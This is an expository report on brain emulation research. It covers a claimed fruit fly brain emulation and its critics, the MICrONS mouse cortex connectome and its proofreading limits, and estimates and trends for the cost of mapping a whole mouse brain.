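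This approach also requires researchers to know what a circuit is for. Biologists have studied motion detection in flies for decades, so it was an unusually good place to start. For many other parts of the brain, nobody could write down a suitable training task.

### A fly in a simulated body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that employs Philip Shiu, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a body. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the project much more modestly, as a combination of existing models.

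The brain is Shiu's model, with input from Lappalainen's model of the visual system. The body is NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints that other researchers built from an X-ray scan. Every 15 milliseconds, the software turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, calculates the brain's response, and uses the activity of a few output neurons to steer the body. The movement changes what the fly senses next.

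| Behaviour | What the brain model supplies | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | A signal for forward speed | Leg movements, from a controller trained to imitate real flies |
| Turning | Signals from two types of steering neuron | The conversion of those signals into turning, which Eon set by hand |
| Grooming | The pathway from virtual dust to grooming neurons | Front-leg movements, from the body's controllers |
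| Feeding | The pathway from taste neurons to MN9 | The virtual mouthparts |
| Vision | Activity in visual neurons, which hardly affects behaviour | The virtual eyes and the trained visual model |

Eon Systems calls the visual activity "somewhat 'decorative'" and compares the output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord, but the company uses only a few of them.

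The biggest omission is the nerve cord. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of the demonstration, points out that Eon's fly includes none of the cord's neurons, about 15,000 of which turn general commands into coordinated leg movements. Bates and colleagues' map suggests this gap is serious. Their calculations from the wiring indicate that the strongest influences on a fly's motor neurons usually come from sensors in the same part of the body. Neurons running between the brain and the cord coordinate these local loops, which means that much of the control of movement lies outside the brain.

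Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington group released an experiment showing how misleading a lifelike body can be. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a *C. elegans* worm to the virtual body of a fly. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the result walked very much like a real fly. Worms have no legs, so the worm's brain could not have supplied the realistic walking. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the study illustrates the pitfalls of using deep learning to model biology. One peer reviewer of *The digital sphinx* thought its main purpose was to rebut Eon's claims, and called the company's use of the phrase "brain uploading" deceptive.

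The comparison with the worm experiment is not exact, because Eon set the link between brain and body by hand instead of training it, and Shiu and colleagues had already tested the feeding and grooming pathways in real flies. The worm experiment does not undermine those tests, but it does show that realistic walking is not evidence that the brain model is accurate, particularly when a trained controller moves the legs. Repeating Eon's demonstration with shuffled wiring would show how much of the behaviour depends on the connectome, but Eon does not report such a test in its account.

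Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, who runs the Brain Preservation Foundation and had advised Eon privately. He said he had told the company not to claim it had uploaded a fly "unless you had damn good evidence". Hanson, another Eon adviser, reposted the comment. Michael Andregg of Eon replied that the company could not trace the connections to the muscles because nobody had scanned the mapped fly's body. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes research on brain emulation, argues that a proper test would compare the model's internal activity with a fly's, not only their behaviour.

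The accuracy figures in reports about the demonstration do not describe the virtual fly. The 91 percent is Shiu and colleagues' score for the 164 predictions, which they made and tested before the model had a body. The news site Futurism wrote that the model predicted "the motor behavior of the simulated fly" with 95 percent accuracy, but that figure appears to be the result of the proboscis test. Eon's account gives no accuracy figure for the embodied fly, and it says the demonstration does not prove that a brain's structure is enough to recover everything a fly does.

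The demonstration added a working loop between a brain model and a body. It provided little new evidence about the connectome, since the same model had already produced the signals for feeding and grooming without a body.

Researchers at the Janelia Research Campus, which led the male map, have since connected a fly's nervous system to its muscles in more detail. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports that they presented the work at the Society for Neuroscience's 2026 meeting. They linked each of the 96 muscles in a virtual fly's legs to the motor neurons that control it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord had activity patterns similar to those in living flies. Activating these neurons in the model made the fly turn. Helen Yang, a neuroscientist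 who helped build one of the fly connectomes, called the approach very promising. The team had not yet released the model, so others could not test it. The model also relies on machine learning as well as on the wiring.

Hobbyists also used the male map to control video games and robots in September 2026. boat.horse's *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) ran all 166,700 neurons faster than real time on a consumer graphics card. But in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the projects whose code he could locate did not show a full loop from sensing to movement.

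### Which behaviour does wiring predict?

Wiring has been most useful for short, inborn pathways from a sense to a movement that rely mainly on ordinary synapses. For feeding and antennal grooming, it predicts which neurons take part and whether they promote or suppress the behaviour. Sapkal and colleagues used Shiu's model to find neurons that stop a fly walking when it tastes sugar. For motion detection, where timing matters, wiring was enough only after the model was trained on a task that researchers already understood.

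These successes are consistent with the worm experiments, in which signals often failed to follow the wiring. Shiu and colleagues cite that result and expect their model to do badly wherever neurons communicate mostly outside synapses. The fly pathways simulated successfully so far may be the ones where communication outside synapses matters least.

The fly results are also evidence about flies in general rather than about any one fly. Shiu and colleagues built their model from the wiring of a single female and tested its predictions on other flies. This could work because flies' brains are so alike. Berg and colleagues matched 96.4 percent of the neurons in a male's brain to types in the female maps. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the models are a first step towards a species-generic emulation.

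An individual fly's memories are more likely to lie where its brain differs from other flies' brains. Dorkenwald and colleagues note that the main neurons of the mushroom body, which flies need to learn about smells, vary widely between individuals, and that some of their connections are close to random. A map of one fly's mushroom body might therefore contain traces of what that fly had learned, but the researchers who built these models haven't tried to recover them. That would require something like Sandberg and Bostrom's test with trained animals.

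The synapses in Shiu's model never change, and those in Lappalainen's stop changing once training ends, so neither model can learn from experience as a fly does. Forming a new memory would therefore be harder than recovering an old one. Eon's virtual fly has the same limitation. It also lacks hunger, tiredness, mating state and the other internal conditions that change how a real fly responds to the same stimulus. For example, a real fly will ignore sugar when it is full.

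Eon's virtual fly also has a narrow range of behaviour. It walks, turns, grooms its antennae and eats, whereas real flies also fly, court, fight, find their way over long distances and remember what they have learned. In Eon's brain model, the company found, signals from an approaching object reach the neurons that trigger escape, but when Eon reported this, the virtual body could not yet run away.

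## How much of the mouse brain has been mapped?

When Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field in September 2025, the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone had mapped down to its synapses was about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or 0.2 percent of the brain. That piece holds nearly as many neurons as a whole fly brain, but proofreaders have corrected the axons of only about 2 percent of those neurons, because mouse neurons are much longer than fly neurons and take far more work to trace.

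### A cubic millimetre of visual cortex

In 1979 Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, wrote that it was no use asking for "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" together with the firing of all its neurons. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set up the MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) in 2016, and the project came close to producing both. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the main dataset.

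The work began at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston with calcium imaging of a living mouse. The mouse stood on a treadmill with its head held still and watched film clips, sports videos, computer-generated scenes and moving patterns. A microscope filmed its visual cortex while other instruments tracked its eye movements, pupil size and running. Over a week the team made 14 recordings, each about 84 minutes long. They recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons in overlapping batches of about 8,000 on average, so no recording includes all of them. The team did not record inhibitory neurons.

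The mouse then went to the Allen Institute, where a machine cut the same piece of cortex into 27,972 sections about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the machine in shifts day and night for 12 days, because losing several sections in a row would interrupt the tracing of every neuron that passed through them. Five automated electron microscopes took about six months to produce two petabytes (2,000 terabytes) of images. At Princeton University, software aligned the images, traced the cells and located the synapses.

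The sample contains more than 200,000 cells, about 120,000 of them neurons, and the software found 524 million synapses. Bae and colleagues checked the software against 8,611 synapses that people had marked by hand. It had found 89 percent of them, and 96 percent of its detections were correct. Experts used the positions of cells and blood vessels as landmarks to match 15,439 neurons in the map with recordings of the same neurons.

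### How much of the tracing is correct?

The software traces dendrites well because they are fairly thick. When it assigned an incoming synapse to a neuron, it was right 99 percent of the time. Axons are thinner, and the software makes many more mistakes with them. MICrONS Explorer's *Proofreading and Data Quality*, a guide for users of the data, warns against analysing any axon that nobody has corrected. It calls an axon "clean" if proofreaders have removed every piece that belongs to another cell, and "extended" if they have also followed every branch as far as the images allow. The connections recorded for a clean axon are real, but many others may be missing.

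By September 2024, people and software had made more than a million corrections, and 1,433 neurons had axons that were at least clean. For one study of wiring and activity, proofreaders had fully traced the axons and dendrites of 85 excitatory neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues reported over 1,700 corrected axons in January 2025. MICrONS Explorer's *Data Release notes for the Cubic Millimeter (MM^3) Dataset* list 250 more extensions that April and another 250 in the following release. If none of those cells had been counted before, the total reached about 2,200. MICrONS Explorer (2026) added more corrected cells in June 2026 but gave no new total.

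Fewer neurons have had both their axons and dendrites corrected. *Spatial continuity of neurons explains non-random network architecture* (2026) could draw on 189 such neurons in layer 5, one of the cortex's six layers. At 250 a quarter, correcting the axons of all 120,000 neurons would take 120 years, though newer software should shorten that considerably.

Correcting even one axon can identify many connections, because the reconstructions of the dendrites it meets are mostly accurate already. For one neuron with 1,412 outgoing synapses, Bae and colleagues could trace 1,053 to individual receiving cells, and 365 led to cells whose activity the team had recorded. But proofreaders chose neurons to suit particular studies, so the corrected ones are not a random sample of the cortex.

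### Why mouse neurons are harder than fly neurons

The MICrONS sample has slightly fewer neurons than a fly brain, but each one takes much longer to correct by hand. Schons's figure is 40 hours per neuron, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron. At that rate, correcting the whole sample would take about 2,400 person-years, compared with 33 for FlyWire.

Bae and colleagues' figures suggest a similar amount of work. An axon needs 100 to 1,000 corrections, depending on how far proofreaders follow it, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 axon extensions a week. At those rates, a single axon takes from about seven hours to two and a half weeks of full-time work.

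Much of the difference comes from axon length. A fly's brain occupies about 0.04 cubic millimetres, and the mouse sample has a similar number of neurons in more than 20 times the space. The longest excitatory axon that proofreaders had traced in the sample is 18.9 millimetres long and makes 2,483 synapses. One inhibitory axon is 32.3 millimetres long, and the inhibitory axon with the most synapses makes 14,019. These lengths include only the parts inside a block about a millimetre across, so each is the total length of many branches.

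Each mistake does more damage in a long, branching cell. If the software misses a join near the cell body, it cuts off every branch beyond that point. If it wrongly joins two axons, it can attach a large part of one neuron to another. Before correction, the software had fused 17,753 of the sample's neurons into 7,050 objects. An error rate per millimetre that would leave most fly neurons nearly intact can therefore ruin the reconstruction of a mouse neuron.

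Schons points out that fly neurons are much finer than mouse neurons, so mapping them requires sharper images. A method that is sharp enough for a fly's brain should also be sharp enough for a mouse's, but following each mouse neuron through the images takes much longer.

### Predicting what the neurons do

The recordings are useful even without the map. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network to predict how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to video. They first trained its main part, the core, on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. The core learned features of video that help predict activity in any of these mice.

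To model a new mouse, the researchers left the core unchanged and trained only the smaller parts around it. One part uses the direction of the mouse's gaze to work out what it could see. Another adjusts for running and pupil size, which reflect how alert the animal is. A third learns how each neuron's activity depends on the features in the core.

Wang and colleagues scored the predictions by their correlation with the recorded responses, scaled so that 1 is the best any model could do given the neurons' random variation. With less than 30 minutes of recordings from each of four new mice, the model's median score across neurons was above 0.65 on videos not used in training. Networks trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour of data to do as well.

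A harder test used kinds of images absent from the training data, including still photographs, flashing dots and drifting striped patches. For the striped patches, the model passed 0.55 after training on 16 minutes of ordinary video from the new mouse, while networks trained from scratch again needed more than an hour. The model could also estimate the angle of line or edge that a neuron responds to most strongly. For the 11 percent of neurons most selective for angle, its estimate was typically within four degrees of the angle measured in the animal.

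For the MICrONS mouse, which had less training data per recording, the median score ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 across recordings. Squared, these scores mean the model accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the variation a perfect model could have predicted.

Wang and colleagues call such a model a digital twin, but by the 2008 roadmap's definition it is a simulation. They trained it without any anatomical data, and the units in its core do not stand for particular neurons. Each of the mouse's neurons appears only as an output, described by a position in the visual field and 512 numbers for how strongly it responds to each feature. These outputs send no signals to one another, so deleting one would leave the others unchanged. Silencing a neuron in a living cortex, however, changes the input to every cell it connects to. The neurons in Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's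 visual system do affect one another, through connections based on the fly's own wiring.

The 512 numbers do contain some information about anatomy. Using them alone, a simple classifier sorted excitatory neurons into 11 types with 32 percent accuracy, against 9 percent by chance. Emulating a mouse would require the reverse, inferring activity from anatomy.

### Which neurons connect to which?

The second major finding used the map and the recordings together. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) tested Peters' rule, which Blue Brain had assumed. Under this rule, every contact between two neurons has the same chance of becoming a synapse. The paper tested whether that chance depends on what the two neurons respond to.

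The researchers started with 148 neurons that had corrected axons and 4,811 recorded neurons that received synapses from them. Excluding cells that responded unreliably or whose responses the digital twin predicted poorly left 144 and 3,920. They compared the neurons each axon connected to with two other groups: neurons whose dendrites came within five micrometres of the axon but formed no synapse with it, and neurons in the same region that the axon never came near. To measure how similarly two neurons respond, they ran 250 new video clips through the digital twin and correlated the two neurons' predicted activity.

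Connected neurons had the most similar responses, followed by neurons that the axon passed close to without connecting, and then neurons it never approached. Axons ran more often beside the dendrites of neurons with similar responses, and they also formed more synapses per millimetre alongside those dendrites, which contradicts Peters' rule. The pattern held within the primary visual cortex, among the higher visual areas, and in both directions between them. It also appeared when Ding and colleagues used the mouse's recorded responses instead of the digital twin's predictions.

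Two neurons can respond to similar features, such as a particular texture or motion, or to similar locations in the visual field. Axons ran further beside another neuron's dendrites when the two neurons were alike in either way. Where an axon and a dendrite were already side by side, a synapse was more likely only if the neurons responded to similar features.

In three of the four pathways tested, neurons that receive signals from the same cell were also more alike than this rule alone would predict. Ding and colleagues found similar patterns in an artificial network of 1,000 units after training it to classify images. Removing connections between similar units reduced the network's accuracy more than removing random connections of equal strength, which suggests that the pattern may help the brain process images too.

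Neurons that respond similarly tend to have larger synapses between them, but the relationship is too weak to reconstruct a wiring diagram from activity. Across 6,608 connected pairs, the correlation between response similarity and synapse size was 0.032, so similarity explained about 0.1% of the variation in size. Someone building a generic model of mouse cortex could use this relationship to make better guesses than Blue Brain did, but copying a particular mouse would still require that mouse's connectome.

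All of these data come from excitatory neurons in one mouse. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) reports the same tendency among 19 neurons and 570 of their partners, but those neurons are also from the MICrONS mouse. Smaller experiments on other mice had already found that similar neurons in the primary visual cortex tend to connect, so that part of the finding does not depend on one animal. The true effect is probably larger than the measured one, because some of the pairs that Ding and colleagues counted as unconnected may have synapses on untraced parts of the axon.

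### The mouse and human samples in proportion

A mouse brain has a volume of nearly 500 cubic millimetres. Most of its 70 million neurons are in the cerebellum, and only about 8.6 million are in the neocortex, the outer sheet that includes the visual areas. The MICrONS sample contains about one in 600 of the brain's neurons, or one in 70 of those in the neocortex.

The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, taken from a woman's temporal cortex. It is 0.00007 percent of a human brain, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 million such samples. Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully proofread neurons among the roughly 16,000 identified in it.

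| | Fly brain (FlyWire) | Mouse cortex (MICrONS) | Human cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 0.04 mm³ | About 1 mm³ | About 1 mm³ |
| Share of the brain | All of it | 0.2% | 0.00007% |
| Neurons | 139,255 | About 120,000 | About 16,000 |
| Synapses detected | About 130 million | 524 million | About 150 million |
| Proofreading | Whole brain | Over 1,700 axons, many incomplete (January 2025) | 104 neurons |

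Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created* reports that when an axon in the human sample connected to another cell, it made just one synapse with it in 96.5 percent of cases. Missing one synapse in a map of human cortex would therefore usually mean losing the connection, whereas gaps in the fly map rarely hide a strong connection.

A block of cortex also lacks much of its input. Signals from the eyes reach the visual cortex through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, but proofreaders can trace the axons from the thalamus only after they enter the sample. A simulation of the MICrONS wiring would need made-up signals for these and all the other severed incoming axons. This is less of a problem for models of the whole fly brain, which can start from the sensory neurons.

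### The next ten cubic millimetres

Mapped volumes have grown quickly. The MICrONS team's second sample was about 300 times the size of its first, which measured 250 by 140 by 90 micrometres. The next target is ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent of a mouse brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began BRAIN CONNECTS, a five-year, $150 million programme that funds 11 projects to develop methods for mapping connections across whole brains.

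Two of the projects aim for samples of about this size. A Harvard-led group that includes Google Research received $33 million to map ten cubic millimetres of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Changes in the NIH's priorities in early 2025 seem to have affected the group's funding. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the technical work appeared to be continuing without NIH support.

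The other project, led by the Allen Institute, received about $6.1 million for its first year. The team plans to image up to ten cubic millimetres along a loop that connects the cortex, the basal ganglia (which help select actions) and the thalamus. It will run two 91-beam electron microscopes in parallel, and it intends to link the cells it maps to cell types known from their gene activity. If the project keeps to its five-year schedule, it will finish in about 2028.

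Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of these microscopes. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, also allowed five years for imaging but assumed 20 microscopes, and estimated that the complete map could take up to 17 years. Schons, who cites the Wellcome report, thinks newer imaging and proofreading methods could reduce the total to about five years.

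## What does scanning a brain cost, and how fast is the cost falling?

With 2023 methods, mapping a whole mouse brain would have cost about $8 billion to $22 billion. Most of that would have paid people to correct the software's tracing, and less than 4 percent would have gone to imaging. Newer methods could cut the total greatly, but laboratories have tested them only on small pieces of tissue.

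### The price of one mouse brain

The 2023 estimate comes from Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*, the report that said a complete mouse map could take up to 17 years. Schons quotes its figures for imaging and proofreading. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adds the cost of aligning and segmenting the images.

| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging with 20 electron microscopes | 5 years | $200–300 million |
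| Alignment and segmentation | 2 years | About $800 million |
| Proofreading | 7–15 years | $7–21 billion |

These figures are rough. Payne also puts proofreading at $2 billion a year, or $14–30 billion over 7 to 15 years. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* gives the overall estimate as about 15 years and $10 billion.

Wellcome estimates that proofreading a mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years. If a person-year is 2,000 hours, that is a little under three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. Schons's figure of 40 hours per neuron, which would bring the total to 1.4 million person-years if applied to the whole brain, is for complex neurons in the cortex. Most of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, and many of those are small.

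The cost of proofreading depends almost as much on wages as on hours. The $7–21 billion range that Schons quotes, spread over 100,000 person-years, works out to $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year. Zanichelli and colleagues assume that outsourced proofreaders earn $10 an hour, and at that wage the same work would cost $2 billion. The lower wage may help explain why their estimate for proofreading a mouse brain, "upwards of $1 billion", is far below Schons's range.

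Segmentation is cheaper, but Wellcome's estimate for a whole mouse brain assumes large economies of scale. WEBKNOSSOS's price list, *End-to-end solution for connectomic reconstruction*, lists prices of €30,000 to €80,000 to align, trace and find the synapses in a dataset of 0.5 to 5 terabytes. Even at the lowest price per terabyte in that range, processing the 500,000 terabytes that Wellcome expected from a mouse brain would cost €8 billion, about ten times what Wellcome allowed for this step.

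### Storing the images

The amount of data depends on the size of the voxels, and halving their width multiplies their number by eight. A mouse brain imaged at 10 nanometres contains about 5 × 10^17 voxels. At two bytes each, they fill one exabyte, or a million terabytes. Imaging at 25 nanometres, which is coarser than most laboratories want, would need only 64,000 terabytes.

Payne estimates that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in commercial cloud storage would cost more than $1 billion, several times the cost of taking the images. Compression could remove most of this storage cost. Zanichelli and colleagues cite software that shrinks electron microscope images by a factor of up to 128 without making the neurons harder to trace. With 128-fold compression and the same price per terabyte, storage would cost about $8 million.

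The compressed images may still lack something an emulation needs. The test was whether software could trace neurons as well as before, and tracing does not require every detail inside a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues expect early projects to keep enough raw data to show the structures inside cells, since nobody knows which of them matter. Projects could instead extract what they need as the images arrive and discard the rest, but then they could not recover a detail that turned out to be important.

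### How fast has the cost per neuron fallen?

The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Schons uses flies as the example, while Zanichelli and colleagues give the figure for larval zebrafish. For rodents, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron.

Schons calculates how low these costs would have to be for a $1 billion project. That budget allows about $14 for each of a mouse's 70 million neurons and a little over one cent for each of a human's 86 billion. He rounds these to $10 and $0.01.

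Going from $16,500 to $100 is a 165-fold fall. If it took 38 years, from 1986 to 2024, the cost halved every

38 × log 2 / log 165 ≈ 5.2 years.

On this trend, a further fall from $1,000 to $10 would take 6.6 halvings, or about 34 years, and a fall from $1,000 to $0.01 would take 16.6 halvings, or about 86 years. A $1 billion map of a mouse brain would arrive around 2060, and one of a human brain around 2112.

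How far the cost must fall depends heavily on the starting figure. A laboratory might pay a service $1,000 to proofread a complex neuron, though the labour itself costs about $400 (40 hours at $10 an hour). Both figures are for some of the hardest neurons to trace, while the targets of $10 and $0.01 are averages over a whole brain. Wellcome's estimate, which includes imaging and segmentation, works out to between $115 and $315 per neuron across all 70 million neurons.

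| Cost per neuron today | Years until $10 | Years until $0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (price of proofreading a complex neuron) | 34 | 86 |
| $400 (labour for the same neuron) | 27 | 79 |
| $115–315 (average over a whole mouse brain) | 18–26 | 70–77 |

The average is the fairer starting point for a mouse, and using it brings the date forward to about 2044–2052. The $0.01 column assumes a human neuron costs no more than a mouse neuron, which is probably too optimistic.

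The trend is weak evidence because it consists of two points from different animals. Neurons differ greatly in length and branching, so the cost of mapping a worm neuron is a poor guide to the cost of mapping a mouse neuron in any year. The size of a project also affects the average cost per neuron. The worm map cost about $5 million. At $100 a neuron, a map of a fly's brain costs about $14 million, nearly three times as much, but covers some 460 times as many neurons. Part of the fall therefore comes from spreading the costs of equipment and method development over a larger brain. Two points also cannot show whether the cost fell steadily or mostly in the last few years, after software took over the tracing.

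Comparisons within one species avoid some of these problems. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) notes that the first worm connectome took a decade, while a later group completed eight in two years. The later group was 40 times faster per worm, so the time per worm halved about every seven years over the 35 years between the two projects. Cost has fallen faster than that.

Proofreading in mouse cortex has sped up much more quickly. In 2019 Motta and colleagues published a reconstruction of 486,000 cubic micrometres that took 4,000 hours of mostly manual correction, or about 120 cubic micrometres per hour. Schons gives a rate of 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour for a tool released in 2025. That is about 550 times the 2019 rate, but the two teams used different images and may have had different standards for a finished neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues say that such differences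 currently make it impossible to draw a precise historical trend.

A cheap map of a mouse brain within a decade would therefore require costs to fall faster than their long-run trend. Three recent methods are the main candidates for speeding up the decline.

### PATHFINDER

Google Research introduced PATHFINDER, the tool with the rate of 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour, in 2025. It first divides the images into short segments of axon and dendrite, then generates many ways of joining them. A neural network trained on thousands of human-checked reconstructions checks whether each combination has the shape of a real neuron. For example, it can reject a combination that would give a cell two unrelated axons, an error that older software might have left for a person to find.

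Google's team tested PATHFINDER on axons in a volume of mouse cortex and reported that people could proofread up to 84 times as much tissue per hour. That comparison implies an older rate of 800 cubic micrometres per hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 310,000 person-years, three times Wellcome's estimate. Measured against Wellcome's estimate, the improvement is closer to 27-fold.

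A later Google result provides a check on this. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, added millions of artificial neuron shapes to PATHFINDER's training data. This reduced errors by 4.4 percent, which they estimate would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. Rieger (2026), in the accompanying paper, *MoGen*, puts the saving at "over 157 person-years". If the work is proportional to the number of errors, the total before the improvement was about 157 / 0.044, or 3,600 person-years, close to the 3,700 calculated from PATHFINDER's hourly rate.

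| Basis of the estimate | Proofreading for a whole mouse brain (person-years) |
|---|---|
| 40 hours for every neuron | 1.4 million |
| 800 cubic micrometres per hour | 310,000 |
| Wellcome's 2023 report | 100,000 |
| PATHFINDER's reported rate | 3,700 |
| Google's saving of 157 person-years | 3,600 |

At the wages implied by Wellcome's estimate, 3,700 person-years would cost $260 million to $780 million. At $10 an hour they would cost $74 million. Proofreading would then cost about as much as imaging instead of dozens of times more.

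These totals extrapolate from a small part of the cortex to the whole brain, where many axons run long distances between regions. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the images in the PATHFINDER test as high quality and name missing sections and other imaging defects as a major cause of errors. A project that ran 20 microscopes for years would have to maintain that quality throughout. Januszewski, the lead author of the PATHFINDER paper, still describes the reconstruction of whole mammalian brains as "far out of reach".

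Other tools have produced smaller gains. *Autoproof* (2025) describes software trained on past proofreading decisions on the male fly map that could make 90 percent of the merges with 20 percent of the effort. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a 33.4 percent cut in proofreading time. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite a fivefold gain in a newer sample of mouse hippocampus, which would cut the cost of a complex axon from $400 to about $80. Since all these tools fix some of the same errors, their gains cannot simply be multiplied.

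### Protein barcodes

E11 Bio, the nonprofit where Payne works, wants to make neurons easier to tell apart before software traces them. Its method, PRISM, uses viruses to carry genes for 18 marker proteins into the brain. Each neuron makes a random combination of these proteins, which serves as its barcode. Since each protein is either present or absent, there are 2^18, or 262,144, possible barcodes. Technicians then expand the tissue, stain it for a few proteins at a time and image it after each round.

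When a damaged section interrupts an axon, software that follows shapes alone has to guess which fragment on the far side belongs to the axon. With barcodes, the software can look for a fragment with the same proteins. In E11 Bio's test, this worked across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. Barcodes also made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as with a single colour.

The test covered about 10 million cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus, or one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. In a whole mouse brain, with 70 million neurons and 262,144 barcodes, about 270 neurons would share each barcode. Sharing is a problem only when the software might confuse the neurons with each other. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with a 25-protein code, only about 10 million neurons even in a human brain would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to.

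Delivering the barcodes is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a recently developed virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of the brain's cells, whereas a complete map needs nearly all of them. The proteins also spread unevenly within a neuron, so the far end of an axon can seem to have a different barcode from the cell body. Because the viruses have to work in a living animal, the method could not be used on the brain of someone who had already died. Using it on a person would require genetically modifying most of their neurons first.

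Payne plans to increase both the number of barcodes and the volume of tissue about tenfold a year, and to map a whole mouse brain by the end of 2029. Starting from a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, tenfold annual growth would reach the mouse brain's 500 cubic millimetres in a little under five years. E11 Bio would need to map about one cubic millimetre by the end of 2026, and most of the increase in volume would come in the last two years. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that mapping a whole brain with barcodes was not yet possible.

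### Expansion microscopy

Light microscopes are much cheaper than the electron microscopes used for large maps, but until recently they could not show tissue finely enough to trace every neuron, even when the tissue was physically expanded first (expansion microscopy). LICONN, published by Tavakoli and colleagues in 2025, was the first expansion method shown to make this possible in mouse brain tissue. They expanded the tissue about 16-fold in each direction and stained all its proteins, so that an ordinary laboratory microscope could resolve details of about 20 nanometres across and 50 nanometres in depth. They then traced the neurons with the same kind of software that electron microscopists use. After people corrected the software's output, the tracing was about as accurate as in good electron microscope images.

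LICONN can also show specific proteins in the same tissue. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and one that reveals direct electrical connections. The lack of this information has limited models of the fly's brain.

The main LICONN sample measured about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre and took 6.5 hours to image. At that rate, one microscope would take about 370 years to image a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that the fastest electron microscopes, which scan with 91 beams at once, would need about 80 microscope-years, so 20 of them could finish in four years. That estimate is projected from the microscopes' speed, since nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at that resolution. LICONN's slowness may not matter much for a mouse, because the 75 light microscopes needed to finish in five years would cost less than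 $20 million if each cost $250,000.

A faster light microscope, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million voxels per second, compared with about 17 million for LICONN, and has imaged entire mouse brains in a day per colour. But those brains were expanded only threefold, and the team was following a small number of labelled neurons. Even with fourfold expansion, ExA-SPIM resolves only about 250 nanometres across and 750 in depth, which is far too coarse to trace every axon. The next step is to combine its speed with LICONN's detail, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

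Whole brains also present problems that a tiny sample does not. Laboratories usually expand sections 50 to 70 micrometres thick, so every long axon in a mouse brain would cross many cuts. Expanded 16-fold in each direction, a mouse brain would fill about two litres and a human brain nearly five cubic metres. Combining LICONN with barcodes would multiply the imaging work, because technicians would have to image the tissue once for each set of proteins. E11 Bio's test used only fivefold expansion, and expanding the same tissue 16-fold would produce 33 times the volume to image.

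Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, think that none of the necessary technologies is fully mature, but that they are improving fast enough that imaging a whole mouse brain might soon be feasible. X-ray microscopes are another possibility, since they can image thick tissue without slicing it. For now they depend on a few heavily booked particle accelerators and have resolved individual synapses only in small samples.

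### Could a mouse brain cost $100 million?

Schons's essay gives two prices for a first mouse brain map. Near the beginning, he writes that recent breakthroughs offer a path to one in about five years for $100 million. Later he puts the cost in the "low hundreds of millions", with further maps costing tens of millions each once the microscopes are paid for. The later estimate explicitly assumes that software will do nearly all the proofreading.

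PATHFINDER alone would not bring the price down to $100 million, which also requires cheaper imaging and segmentation. If proofreading cost $260–780 million instead of Wellcome's figure, and imaging and segmentation costs stayed the same, the total would be about $1.3 billion to $1.9 billion. Segmentation would then be the largest or second-largest expense.

Payne thinks expansion microscopy can match the resolution and speed of electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost, and more efficient software can make segmentation 10 to 100 times cheaper. He also expects barcodes to remove most of the proofreading, and predicts that the total cost will fall at least 100-fold. A 100-fold reduction would bring the Wellcome estimate down to between $80 million and $220 million, a range that includes both of Schons's figures. But the prediction depends on several improvements succeeding together at a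 scale where none has been tested, and Payne's organisation is developing one of them.

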